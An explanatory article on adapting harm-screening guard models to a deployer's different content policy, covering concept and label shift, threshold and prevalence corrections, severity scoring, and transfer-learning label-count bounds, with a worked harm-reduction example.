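# Adapting a Safety Classifier to a Different Definition of Harm

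## What changes when a deployer defines harm differently from the training labels?

A guard model is a classifier that screens users' messages to an AI system, or the system's answers, and flags those that count as harmful. Companies run guard models alongside chatbots and other AI products, usually as separate and much smaller programs. The organisation that uses a guard model, called its deployer, decides what happens to a flagged item, such as blocking it, sending it to a human reviewer or only logging it.

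Deployers often use a classifier trained on someone else's definition of harm. A developer writes a policy, annotators label thousands of examples by it, and training fits the classifier to those labels. For a deployer with a different policy, the classifier may be very accurate by a standard the deployer does not share. Here, the old policy is the definition used for the training labels, and the new policy is the one the deployer wants to enforce, regardless of when each was written. Adapting the classifier means making its flags match the new policy, ideally without labeling a whole training set again.

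*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the developers' report on a compact guard model, says that the model's list of harms "encodes one deployment policy" and is not a claim about harm in general. It advises operators with a different policy to relabel the data and retrain. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) traces the mismatch between training labels and a deployer's policy to the collected moderation datasets that developers often train on. The labels in those datasets follow the source's policy, which may differ from the deployer's.

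### How labeled examples fix the boundary

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of Meta's Llama Guard models. It splits a policy into a taxonomy (a fixed list of harm categories with their definitions) and guidelines for what is and isn't allowed within each category. Meta's in-house red team, staff who normally attack AI systems to find their failures, labeled 13,997 pairs of a user's prompt and an AI response. They marked 7,228 of the prompts as safe, 566 as concerning regulated or controlled substances and 89 as concerning suicide or self-harm. Training on three quarters of the data adjusted the model's weights so that its outputs matched the labels more closely.

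Such training produces a decision boundary, which separates the inputs the classifier flags from those it lets pass. For drugs, that boundary is based on a few hundred labels. If the red team had labeled the same prompts under a more permissive guideline, the same training procedure would have produced a different boundary.

The mix of training examples matters as well as their labels. The Qwen Team trained its guard model on 1.19 million examples, and its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from an even split made the model more permissive. The model now classified some borderline test items as safe instead of unsafe, although the policy had not changed.

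Most guard models produce a score before they produce a verdict, and the classifier flags an item when its score is above a cut-off called the threshold. For Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a later model in the series, the score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its output, according to its model card. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and in its guide OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Raising the threshold reduces the number of flags but does not change the order in which the classifier ranks the items.

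Three measures describe how good the flags are. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is low whenever either of them is low. On Meta's own English test of AI responses, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 94.7%, a recall of 93.1% and an F1 of 93.9%.

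Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of traffic that is harmful. In the same test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless responses. Most traffic is normally harmless, so even this small fraction can produce many false flags. If 40 of every 1,000 responses were harmful, the same error rates would yield about 37 correct flags and 38 false ones, for a precision of 49%.

"Harmful" in all of these definitions means harmful under a particular policy. If a deployer changes the policy, a classifier's precision and recall can fall even when it flags the same content as before, because the deployer has changed which content should be flagged. Meta makes the same point about comparisons between guard models. Each model follows its own policy, so each should do best on a test set with a similar policy.

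### How two policies can differ

Policies can differ in several ways, and a single deployer may face more than one of them. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model built for changing policies, allows for a subset of the default rules, a narrower or broader version of them, or new rules for a special domain. Published policies include real examples of these differences and of two less visible ones, in which the category names or even the whole text stay the same.

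The simplest difference is strictness. Two policies may rank items by harm in the same order but draw the line between safe and unsafe at different points. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets a baseline for all providers and assumes that some will be stricter. The Qwen Team built this difference into its model with a middle label, "controversial", for items whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The deployer counts these items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation test set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The same model's score therefore depends on how closely its strictness matches the test set's.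 Strictness may not be the only difference between the two sets, though, since the better F1 on OpenAI's was still about ten points below the better one on Aegis.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also finds that labels differ more between test sets for users' prompts than for AI responses. It hypothesises that some organisations allow a borderline prompt and rely on the AI system to answer it safely, while others block it.

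Other changes add an exception to an existing rule. In 2021 Meta removed an Instagram post about the benefits of ayahuasca, a psychoactive brew that indigenous peoples of South America have long used in ceremonies. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal and recommended allowing positive discussion of traditional and religious drug use. Meta changed its policy in 2023, according to its *Enabling Discourse on Substance Use in Traditional or Religious Contexts*. Its current policy, *Restricted Goods and Services*, lets adults see posts that speak well of entheogens, which are drugs taken for spiritual purposes, but still forbids attempts to buy or sell them. Praise for cocaine or heroin remains banned. An exception like this changes the labels of a small group of items without changing those of similar items, whereas a general loosening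 of the drug rule would affect both.

A policy can also add or remove categories. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced two new ones: "illicit", for advice on how to commit wrongdoing, and "illicit/violent", for wrongdoing that involves violence. OpenAI's example is the phrase "how to shoplift", which earlier categories such as hate, violence and self-harm did not cover. Llama Guard 3 added a category for the abuse of code interpreters, the tools an AI system uses to run programs. *AILuminate* lets people who apply its standard turn off hazards it classes as contextual.

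A change in definition is harder to notice when the category keeps its name. Llama Guard had a category for suicide and self-harm in 2023, and Llama Guard 3 has one too. The later definition lists disordered eating, which the earlier one did not mention. The earlier definition also treated any reply to a person who expressed an intent to self-harm as inappropriate unless it provided links to health resources, "even if entirely supportive". The later one has no such clause and covers only responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. Some items therefore became harmful and others stopped being harmful under the same heading. Other differences in definition don't change what a deployer blocks. For example, OpenAI files hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, under harassment instead of hate, which makes no difference to a deployer who blocks both categories.

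Finally, two readers can interpret the same words differently. In December 2022 an Instagram user posted ten drawings about ketamine treatment for depression and anxiety. According to the Oversight Board's *Promoting Ketamine for non-FDA approved treatments* (2023), Meta removed and restored the post three times under its drug rule. Human reviewers made the first two removals, and an automated system that follows moderators' past decisions made the third. Ketamine can fall under both parts of the rule, which allowed users to promote drugs that need a prescription or a medical professional and forbade them to promote drugs taken "to achieve a high".

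Meta concluded that a post about ketamine treatment was acceptable because medical professionals had administered the drug. The Oversight Board read Meta's rule as allowing such posts only when they make medical supervision clear, and this one mentioned no diagnosis or medical staff. The Board ordered Meta to remove the post, partly for that reason and partly because it was a paid promotion. Meta complied but declined to write the Board's reading into the rule, arguing in *Post Describing an Experience with Ketamine as a Medical Treatment* (2023) that people would then have to disclose private medical details to keep legitimate posts online. A deployer that adopted Meta's rule word for word but read it as the Board did would need different labels from Meta's.

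*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on examples generated from the rules in more than 150 policy documents, which covered eight domains, including social media, finance, law and human resources. The paper points out that a category such as privacy violation means different things on a social network and in a personnel department. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 62.1 on messaging platforms' rules and 5.3 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, while the older Llama Guard 2 scored 49.7 and 47.8. These gaps have several causes, since the domains differ in subject and style as well as in their definitions of harm, but they show that a guard model's results under one policy do not reliably predict its results under another.

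### A worked example: the harm-reduction service

Harm reduction is a public-health approach that tries to prevent injury and death among people who use drugs, whether or not they stop. A hypothetical harm-reduction service runs a chat assistant and screens incoming messages with a guard model it bought. The model's training labels follow a policy like Llama Guard's from 2023, whose drug category covers statements that "could help people to illegally produce, transfer, or consume" controlled substances. Annotators labeled questions about how to take a drug with less risk as harmful, because the user is asking for help with consuming it.

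*Aegis2.0* (2025) includes guidelines that forbid helping people use controlled substances but allow general information about the substances' effects. Many safer-use questions fall between the two, so other annotators might have hesitated over how to label them. For the service, the choice is clear because its purpose is to answer these questions. Meta's *Our Approach to Illicit Drugs and Supporting Communities* warns that overly broad enforcement may keep people from finding local recovery and support resources.

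The service's new policy therefore allows questions about safer use. It continues to forbid requests for sellers. It also forbids something on which the old policy was silent, the promotion of false cures, such as a powder that supposedly ends an opioid addiction overnight. In the terms used above, the new policy adds one exception and one category. Out of 1,000 messages, suppose the numbers are these:

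| Messages | Number | Old policy | New policy | Flagged by a classifier perfect under the old policy? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Benign under both policies | 900 | allowed | allowed | no |
| Ask about safer use | 60 | harmful | allowed | yes, now wrongly |
| Ask where to buy drugs | 30 | harmful | harmful | yes, rightly |
| Promote false cures | 10 | allowed | harmful | no, now wrongly |

If the guard model makes no mistakes under the old policy, it flags 90 messages, the 60 about safer use and the 30 about buying. Under the new policy, only the 30 flags about buying are correct, so precision falls from 100% to 33%. The model misses the 10 false cures, so it catches 30 of the 40 messages that are harmful under the new policy, and recall is 75%. F1 is 46%.

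Seventy of the 1,000 messages (7%) are changed items, meaning their correct label differs between the two policies. They account for every error but are easy to miss in the overall figures. The classifier is still 93% accurate, and prevalence falls by only 50 messages, from 9% to 4%, because 60 messages left the harmful class and 10 joined it.

Some notation makes this easier to state in general. Let $x$ be an item, here a message, and let $y$ be its label, with $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for allowed. The probability that $x$ is harmful is

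$$P_{\text{old}}(y = 1 \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{new}}(y = 1 \mid x)$$

under the old and the new policy respectively. These are probabilities and not plain verdicts because careful annotators can disagree about one item, as the reviewers of the ketamine post did. In the worked example everyone agrees, so a question about safer use has $P_{\text{old}} = 1$ and $P_{\text{new}} = 0$, and a false cure has the reverse. The messages themselves are the same 1,000 throughout. Statisticians call a change of this sort, in the correct label for the same item, concept shift (or posterior drift), as against label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change while the items within each class stay alike. A guard model's score is at best an estimate of $P_{\text{old}}(y = 1 \mid x)$, and the deployer needs $P_{\text{new}}(y = 1 \mid x)$.

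A deployer can adapt a classifier to a new definition of harm in several ways. It can keep the classifier and move its threshold. It can keep the model's features, the numbers that represent each item inside the model, and fit a new head, the small final layer that turns those numbers into a score. It can go further and fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train its weights on new labeled examples. It can switch to a policy-reading classifier, which receives the text of the policy with each item. It can store past items with their current labels as precedents and consult them when a similar item arrives. Or it can relabel the original training data under the new policy and train again.

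## When is moving the threshold or correcting for prevalence enough?

The easiest way to adapt a guard model is to leave its weights alone and change only how the deployer uses its scores. The deployer can move the threshold or rescale the scores to match the share of harmful content in its traffic, and neither requires training. Whether either is enough depends on how the deployer's traffic and labels differ from the training data.

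### Three kinds of shift

Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn item is $x$ and has the label $y$. It splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is the mix of traffic, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label for a given item. $P(y)$ is the prevalence, and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what harmful and harmless items look like. *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem* (Maity, Sun and Banerjee, 2020) defines three kinds of shift by which of these distributions stays fixed.

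| Kind of shift | Stays fixed | Changes | Example at the harm-reduction service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | More users ask about stimulants during festival season, and the policy stays the same |
| Label shift | $P(x \mid y)$ | $P(y)$ | Harmful messages of every kind become twice as common |
| Concept shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | The service starts to allow questions about safer use |

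Researchers who monitor data streams refer to concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, as "real drift" and to a change in $P(x)$ as "virtual drift", according to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023). A deployer that buys a guard model may face several kinds of shift at once, but applying a new policy to the same traffic causes only concept shift.

### Correcting scores for prevalence

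Developers collect harmful examples on purpose, so training sets usually contain a much larger share of them than live traffic does. For instance, nearly half of the prompts that Meta's red team labeled for the first Llama Guard were harmful. A classifier trained on such a set gives scores that are too high for traffic in which harm is rare. If the training set and the traffic differ only by label shift, an exact correction exists.

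It is easiest to derive in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Bayes' rule gives the odds for an item $x$ as

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} \cdot \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}.$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, which depend only on prevalence. Under label shift, the fraction before it is the same in training and in live traffic, so it cancels when one divides the live odds by the training odds. Writing $\pi$ for prevalence, this leaves

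$$\text{odds}_{\text{live}}(x) = \text{odds}_{\text{train}}(x) \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{live}} / (1 - \pi_{\text{live}})}{\pi_{\text{train}} / (1 - \pi_{\text{train}})}.$$

Suppose a model trained at a prevalence of 50% gives a message a score of 0.8, and only 3% of live messages are harmful. The score corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The prior odds were 1 in training and are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, in live traffic. The corrected odds are therefore 4 × 0.031, or about 0.124, which is a probability of about 0.11. Such a message is still four times as likely to occur among harmful messages as among harmless ones, but live traffic has about 32 harmless messages for every harmful one.

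The correction multiplies every item's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how the classifier ranks them. In this example, flagging messages with a corrected probability above 0.5 is the same as keeping the raw scores and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.97. For a single score, correcting for prevalence is a way of choosing a threshold. With several classes, it can also change which class is most probable, because each class has its own ratio of new to old prevalence.

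The formula also fits the finding in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that extra safe training examples made the model more permissive. Doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples halves the prior odds of harm. An item with a score of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. Halving those odds to 0.75 would lower the score to about 0.43, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

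Deployers rarely know how much of their traffic is harmful, but under label shift they can estimate it from unlabeled items. Two standard methods give the same answer on a toy example, in which a guard model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and half of its training set was harmful. On held-out data from the same source, 80% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones score 0.8. The threshold is 0.5, so the model flags only the items that score 0.8. In live traffic, it flags 30% of messages.

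One method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each verdict to items of each true class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed a version that needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Measure recall and the false positive rate on labeled data from the training source. Here they are 0.8 and 0.2.
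2. Run the classifier on unlabeled live traffic and record the share it flags, here 0.3.
3. Find the prevalence that would produce this share. The equation is $0.3 = 0.8\pi + 0.2(1 - \pi)$, so $\pi = (0.3 - 0.2)/(0.8 - 0.2)$, or about 17%.

With more than two classes, the third step becomes a system of linear equations, which one solves by inverting the matrix.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true prevalence under three assumptions. Each class must look the same in live traffic as in training, every class in live traffic must also occur in the training data, and the matrix must be invertible. For two classes, the matrix is invertible if the recall and the false positive rate differ. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but the error bound grows as the classifier gets worse at telling the classes apart. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020)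 describes a variant that builds the matrix from the classifier's scores instead of its verdicts. Maity and colleagues show that, without labels from the new traffic, no method has a better worst-case rate of convergence than the one Lipton and colleagues proposed.

The other method, expectation-maximisation, works with the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave this procedure:

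1. Start with the training prevalence, here 50%.
2. Correct the score of every live item with the odds formula, using the current estimate of prevalence.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate settles.

In the toy example, the estimate falls from 50% to 38%, 31% and 26%, and eventually settles at about 17%. Each round makes the observed traffic more probable under the estimate. This method also assumes label shift, and it needs a large enough sample of new items and scores that are reasonably well calibrated on the training distribution. For example, about 80% of the training items that score 0.8 should be harmful.

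Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers from two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, expectation-maximisation estimated it at 14.7% and the confusion matrix method at 18.1%. Correcting with these estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with expectation-maximisation and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, close to the 94.0% the network reached with the true share. On a diabetes data set, expectation-maximisation raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. When the shares had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%, so they recommend a statistical test for a change in prevalence before applying it.

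### Why unlabeled traffic cannot reveal a new policy

Suppose the harm-reduction service tries these methods after changing its policy. The traffic is the same, so the guard model still flags 90 of every 1,000 messages. The model made no mistakes on the old labels, so the confusion-matrix method estimates a prevalence of 9%, but the new policy has lowered the actual prevalence to 4%. Expectation-maximisation also estimates 9%, because the model's scores have not changed.

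Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the prevalence is unchanged if and only if the distribution of the classifier's outputs is unchanged. The new policy breaks one of those assumptions, that each class keeps the same mix of messages. Questions about safer use made up two thirds of the old harmful class and are absent from the new one. Knowing the true prevalence would not help, because correcting from 9% to 4% multiplies every message's estimated odds of being harmful by about 0.42, whether the user is asking for a seller or for advice on safer use.

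Any method that learns only from the old labels and the unlabeled traffic has the same problem as these two estimators. If two services have identical traffic, but one keeps the old policy and the other adopts the new one, the method receives the same data from both and so produces the same classifier for both. On each of the 70 changed items, that classifier is wrong for one service or the other. The two services' errors therefore add up to at least 70 per 1,000 messages, so at least one service has 35 or more, however much unlabeled traffic the method uses.

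Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that knowing the training distribution and the new $P(x)$ exactly is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. Doing so also requires assumptions that fix the new $P(y \mid x)$. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift fixes it, but the two assumptions can imply different accuracies for the same data.

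Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method for estimating accuracy on new items. It finds the confidence level at which the share of old items above that level equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The share of new items above the same level is then the estimate. Across many ordinary shifts, such as corrupted images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. At the harm-reduction service, though, it would still estimate 100% accuracy after the policy change, when the true accuracy is 93%.

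The same limit applies to thresholds. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return several plausible labels for an uncertain item. They construct two situations that have the same labeled training data and unlabeled traffic but require different thresholds. More unlabeled items improve the estimate of $P(x)$ but don't show which situation is the real one. They note that a known link between the old and new distributions, such as label shift, can remove the ambiguity.

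Automatic monitoring does not remove this limit. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank company shares, proves that under pure concept shift no summary of a model's uncertainty scores detects the change better than chance. A deployer that has rewritten its own policy does not need to detect the change, because it already knows that the labels have changed. But the classifier still lacks information about which items are affected, and that information has to come from the text of the new policy or from labels that follow it.

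### When a new threshold is enough

The deployer needs to supply very little of this information when the new policy is simply stricter or more lenient than the old one. Suppose that the probability of harm under the new policy is an increasing function of the probability under the old,

$$P_{\text{new}}(y = 1 \mid x) = \varphi\big(P_{\text{old}}(y = 1 \mid x)\big).$$

Both policies then rank all items in the same order. If the classifier's scores follow that order, a single threshold reproduces the new policy, and a small labeled sample can show roughly where to put it. Maity and colleagues describe a model of concept shift by Cai and Wei in which $\varphi$ also leaves a probability of one half unchanged. In that case the old threshold is still right.

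Moving the threshold can fail because a guard model's score estimates how likely an item is to break the old policy, not how severe the item is. A mild insult and a death threat may both be almost certain to break that policy. If both score 0.99, no threshold lets a deployer allow the insult and block the threat.

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *BingoGuard*, using AI responses that experts had sorted by severity level. On harmful responses, Llama Guard 3 and their own BingoGuard model gave "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 at every level. For 279 queries, the test set contained several responses of different severity. The order of the probabilities did not match the order of severity for 56 of these queries with Llama Guard 3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with BingoGuard. The probabilities therefore ranked the responses correctly for most queries, but not reliably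 enough to measure severity.

Some guard models also have too little spread in their scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the threshold was set to keep false positives to 1%, the model retained only about a tenth of its recall. A model that gave its verdict directly had well-calibrated scores, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which a simple rescaling reduced to 1.5 points. Such calibration makes a threshold easier to adjust, but the scores are still calibrated to the old policy's labels.

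At the harm-reduction service, the new policy does not follow the guard model's ranking of messages at all. The model learned to give high scores to safer-use questions and requests for sellers, and low scores to false cures and benign messages. If the scores within each pair are thoroughly mixed, raising the threshold lets through equal shares of the safer-use questions and the requests for sellers, while lowering it flags equal shares of the false cures and the benign messages.

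| Threshold | Messages flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raised until half of the old flags disappear | 45 | 15 | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Unchanged | 90 | 30 | 33% | 75% | 46% |
| Lowered until half of the other messages are flagged | 545 | 35 | 6% | 88% | 12% |
| Lowered until everything is flagged | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 100% | 8% |

No threshold improves on the original F1 of 46%. In a luckier case, every request for a seller would score higher than every safer-use question, and a threshold between the two groups would remove all the false flags and raise F1 to 86%. But the old labels wouldn't produce that order, because annotators marked both groups as harmful. The opposite order is just as possible, since a careful question about dosage may name a drug more plainly than a coded request to buy one. Even in the lucky case, the guard model would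 miss all ten false cures.

A threshold can only flag all the items above some point in the ranking. If 1,000 messages all have different scores, moving the threshold can produce only 1,001 of the $2^{1000}$ possible labelings. Adding an exception to the definition means unflagging some high-scoring items while others with similar scores stay flagged, and adding a category means flagging some low-scoring items. Both changes usually require a different ranking.

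### Strictness levels and severity scores

Some recent guard models give deployers more than a yes-or-no verdict, which makes strictness easier to adjust. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a middle label, "controversial," for borderline items. The Qwen Team trained pairs of models on half of the data, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples for the two models in each pair, and then used them to label the other half. The team labeled an item controversial when the two predictions conflicted. This amounts to varying the training prevalence and seeing which verdicts flip, so the middle label mostly marks items near the original decision boundary.

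The extra label improved results on permissive test sets. Without a middle label, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 71.1 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and 70.2 on OpenAI's moderation set. The version with the label scored 80.9 and 80.2 when the label was counted as safe. On the stricter Aegis set, counting it as unsafe raised F1 from 86.1 to 90.9. As with the largest version, the gains depend on choosing the mode that suits each test set.

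Other developers train models to judge severity directly. Yin and colleagues wrote rubrics for 11 topics, with level 0 for safe responses and levels 1 to 4 for increasingly harmful ones. Their model, BingoGuard, reached an average F1 of 78.4 across these levels, against 54.3 for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. People also find severity hard to judge. Agreement between annotators was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

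In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score severity from 0 to 100. A deployer can use the default thresholds, which flag items scoring at least 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, or tune the thresholds on a small labeled sample. The test set has five tiers of severity, and each of the three policies starts flagging at a different tier. Half of the items are benign, and the other four tiers are equal in size. The table gives the two models' F1 on users' prompts after tuning a threshold for each policy. It also gives the F1 of a classifier that flags every item, calculated from the make-up of the test set.

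| Policy | Share of items unsafe | Flagging everything | Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | FlexGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 50% | 66.7 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Moderate | 37.5% | 54.5 | 75.2 | 83.1 |
| Loose | 25% | 40.0 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

Ding and colleagues present the fall in Qwen3Guard's F1 from 83.0 to 67.1 as evidence that tuning thresholds does not make a binary classifier stable across policies. Part of the fall comes from the test set, because F1 tends to drop as unsafe items become rarer, even if error rates stay the same. Comparing Qwen3Guard with FlexGuard under the same policy avoids this problem. FlexGuard leads by only 1 point under the strict policy but by 11 under the loose one, where the task is to tell moderate harm from severe harm. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 under the strict policy, the same as flagging everything would, which suggests that tuning had set its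 threshold to the minimum.

FlexGuard had an advantage in this comparison because its training scores followed the same five tiers as the test. In a further experiment, a model trained on plain safe and unsafe labels had an average F1 of 64.3 on prompts across the three policies. Training on continuous scores created from those same labels raised this only to 64.6. The full method, which used severity scores from a language model that followed a written rubric, reached 81.8. A finer scale therefore helped little until the training data contained information about severity.

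All three policies rank content in the same order and differ only in where they set the threshold, so the test doesn't cover policies that make exceptions or add categories. Setting a separate threshold for each category gives a deployer somewhat more freedom. *PGuard* (2026) presents a guard model from Alibaba that uses the internal features of the AI system it protects. It covers 29 categories of risk, and deployers can set a threshold for each one. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged an F1 of 0.836 on text prompts.

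With a model of this kind, a deployer can be strict about weapons and lenient about profanity. The harm-reduction service would benefit only if the categories separated safer-use questions from requests for sellers and one of them covered false cures. The drug category in Llama Guard's 2023 policy covers both buying and using drugs, so raising its threshold would loosen the rule for both.

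## How many labels does a new policy require in theory?

Changing the threshold cannot add an exception or a new category, so the deployer needs labels that follow the new policy. How many it needs depends mostly on what it can assume about how the two policies are related. Statisticians study this problem as transfer learning or domain adaptation, where old data from a "source" is plentiful and new data from a "target" is scarce.

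### What the old labels can contribute

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a widely used bound. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the shares of items that a classifier $h$ gets wrong on the old and the new data. For every $h$ in a given class of classifiers,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda.$$

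$D$ measures the change in traffic as the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on the old traffic and how often it disagrees on the new. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ over all classifiers $h$ in the class.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that reaches this minimum. The new error of $h$ is at most the new error of $h^*$ plus the share of new traffic on which the two disagree. That share is within $D$ of the share of old traffic on which they disagree, which is at most the sum of their old errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

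If the deployer applies a new policy to the same traffic, $D$ is zero and only $\lambda$ separates the two errors. But $\lambda$ cannot be small when many labels have changed, because every changed item counts as an error under one policy or the other. At the harm-reduction service, $\lambda$ is therefore at least 7%, and the guard model it bought has a combined error of exactly 7%.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on old labels alone cannot be expected to work when $\lambda$ is large. Estimating $\lambda$ takes new labels, and they remark that anyone with enough new labels to do so would not need to adapt an old classifier. They could ignore $\lambda$ in their own experiments, which sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, because words of praise mean much the same for books and for kitchenware. A deployer who adopts a new definition of harm can't rely on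 the old and new labels agreeing in this way.

Old labels can still help when $\lambda$ is large and some new labels are available. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on both sets, with a chosen weight on each. Their result uses the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of items that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, $v$ is 1,601. Once the number of new labels exceeds roughly $v/A^2$, where $A$ is the total difference between old and new data, their bound is lowest when the old labels get zero weight. In their example, $A$ was 0.715 and the threshold was about 3,130 new labels. With $A$ = 0.07, as at the service, it is about 327,000. The formula leaves out constants and describes a bound, not actual errors, but it suggests that old labels stay useful for a long time after a small policy change.

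Training on a mix of the old and new data can still go wrong on the items whose labels changed. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, describe this training as a vote between the two sets on each kind of item. The strength of a set's vote depends on how common such items are in it and how one-sided their labels are. Suppose the vote from the new data is 0.2 for one label and the vote from the old data is 0.3 for the other. If the old data have a share $u$ of the total weight, the combined vote is $0.2(1-u) - 0.3u = 0.2 - 0.5u$, and the new label wins only if $u$ is below 40%.

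The service's labels are unanimous under both policies and the traffic is the same, so the classifier will follow the new policy on safer-use questions only if the old labels have less than 50% of the weight. If the service added 500 new labels to 10,000 old ones and weighted every example equally, the old labels would have 95% of the weight, and the classifier would follow the old policy on every safer-use question. Each new label would need more than 20 times the weight of an old one to change that.

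More old data cannot remove this conflict. Chen and Feng study a family of problems in which the old decision boundary is tilted away from the new one. They measure excess error, meaning error above that of the best possible classifier. With $n$ new labels and $m$ old ones, the best method's worst-case excess error is of order

$$\left[\, n + \frac{s^2}{1/m + \tau^2} \,\right]^{-1},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the part of the old signal that agrees with the new one and $\tau$ limits the tilt. As $m$ grows, the contribution of the old data levels off at $s^2/\tau^2$. With $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, for instance, unlimited old labels are worth about 25 new ones, constants aside.

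### Noisier labels are an easier case

Much more optimistic results exist for a different kind of concept shift. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, consider a large set of labels from crowd workers and a small set from experts. Write $\eta_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $\eta_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the probability that item $x$ gets the label "harmful" in each set. Their model requires, at every $x$,

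$$\big(\eta_{\text{old}}(x) - \tfrac12\big)\big(\eta_{\text{new}}(x) - \tfrac12\big) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\eta_{\text{old}}(x) - \tfrac12\big| \ge C\,\big|\eta_{\text{new}}(x) - \tfrac12\big|^{\gamma}.$$

The second condition limits how much noisier the old labels can be. $C$ is a positive constant, and Cai and Wei call $\gamma$ the relative signal exponent. Suppose experts call an item harmful 90% of the time, so $\eta_{\text{new}}$ is 0.4 above one half. With $C = 1$, crowd workers must call it harmful at least 90% of the time if $\gamma = 1$, but only 66% of the time if $\gamma = 2$. A smaller $\gamma$ means the old labels are more informative.

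Cai and Wei prove that the best achievable excess error, in the worst case, is of order

$$\left(n_{\text{old}}^{\frac{2\beta+d}{2\gamma\beta+d}} + n_{\text{new}}\right)^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of labels and $d$ is the number of features. The smoothness $\beta$, between 0 and 1, describes how gradually $\eta_{\text{new}}$ changes between similar items. The margin exponent $\alpha$ is larger when fewer items have an $\eta_{\text{new}}$ close to one half, where classification is hardest.

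The first term in the brackets is the number of new labels equivalent to the old ones. With two features and $\beta = 1$, 10,000 old labels count as about 464 new ones if $\gamma = 2$ and as 10,000 if $\gamma = 1$. Even without new labels, the excess error goes to zero as the old set grows.

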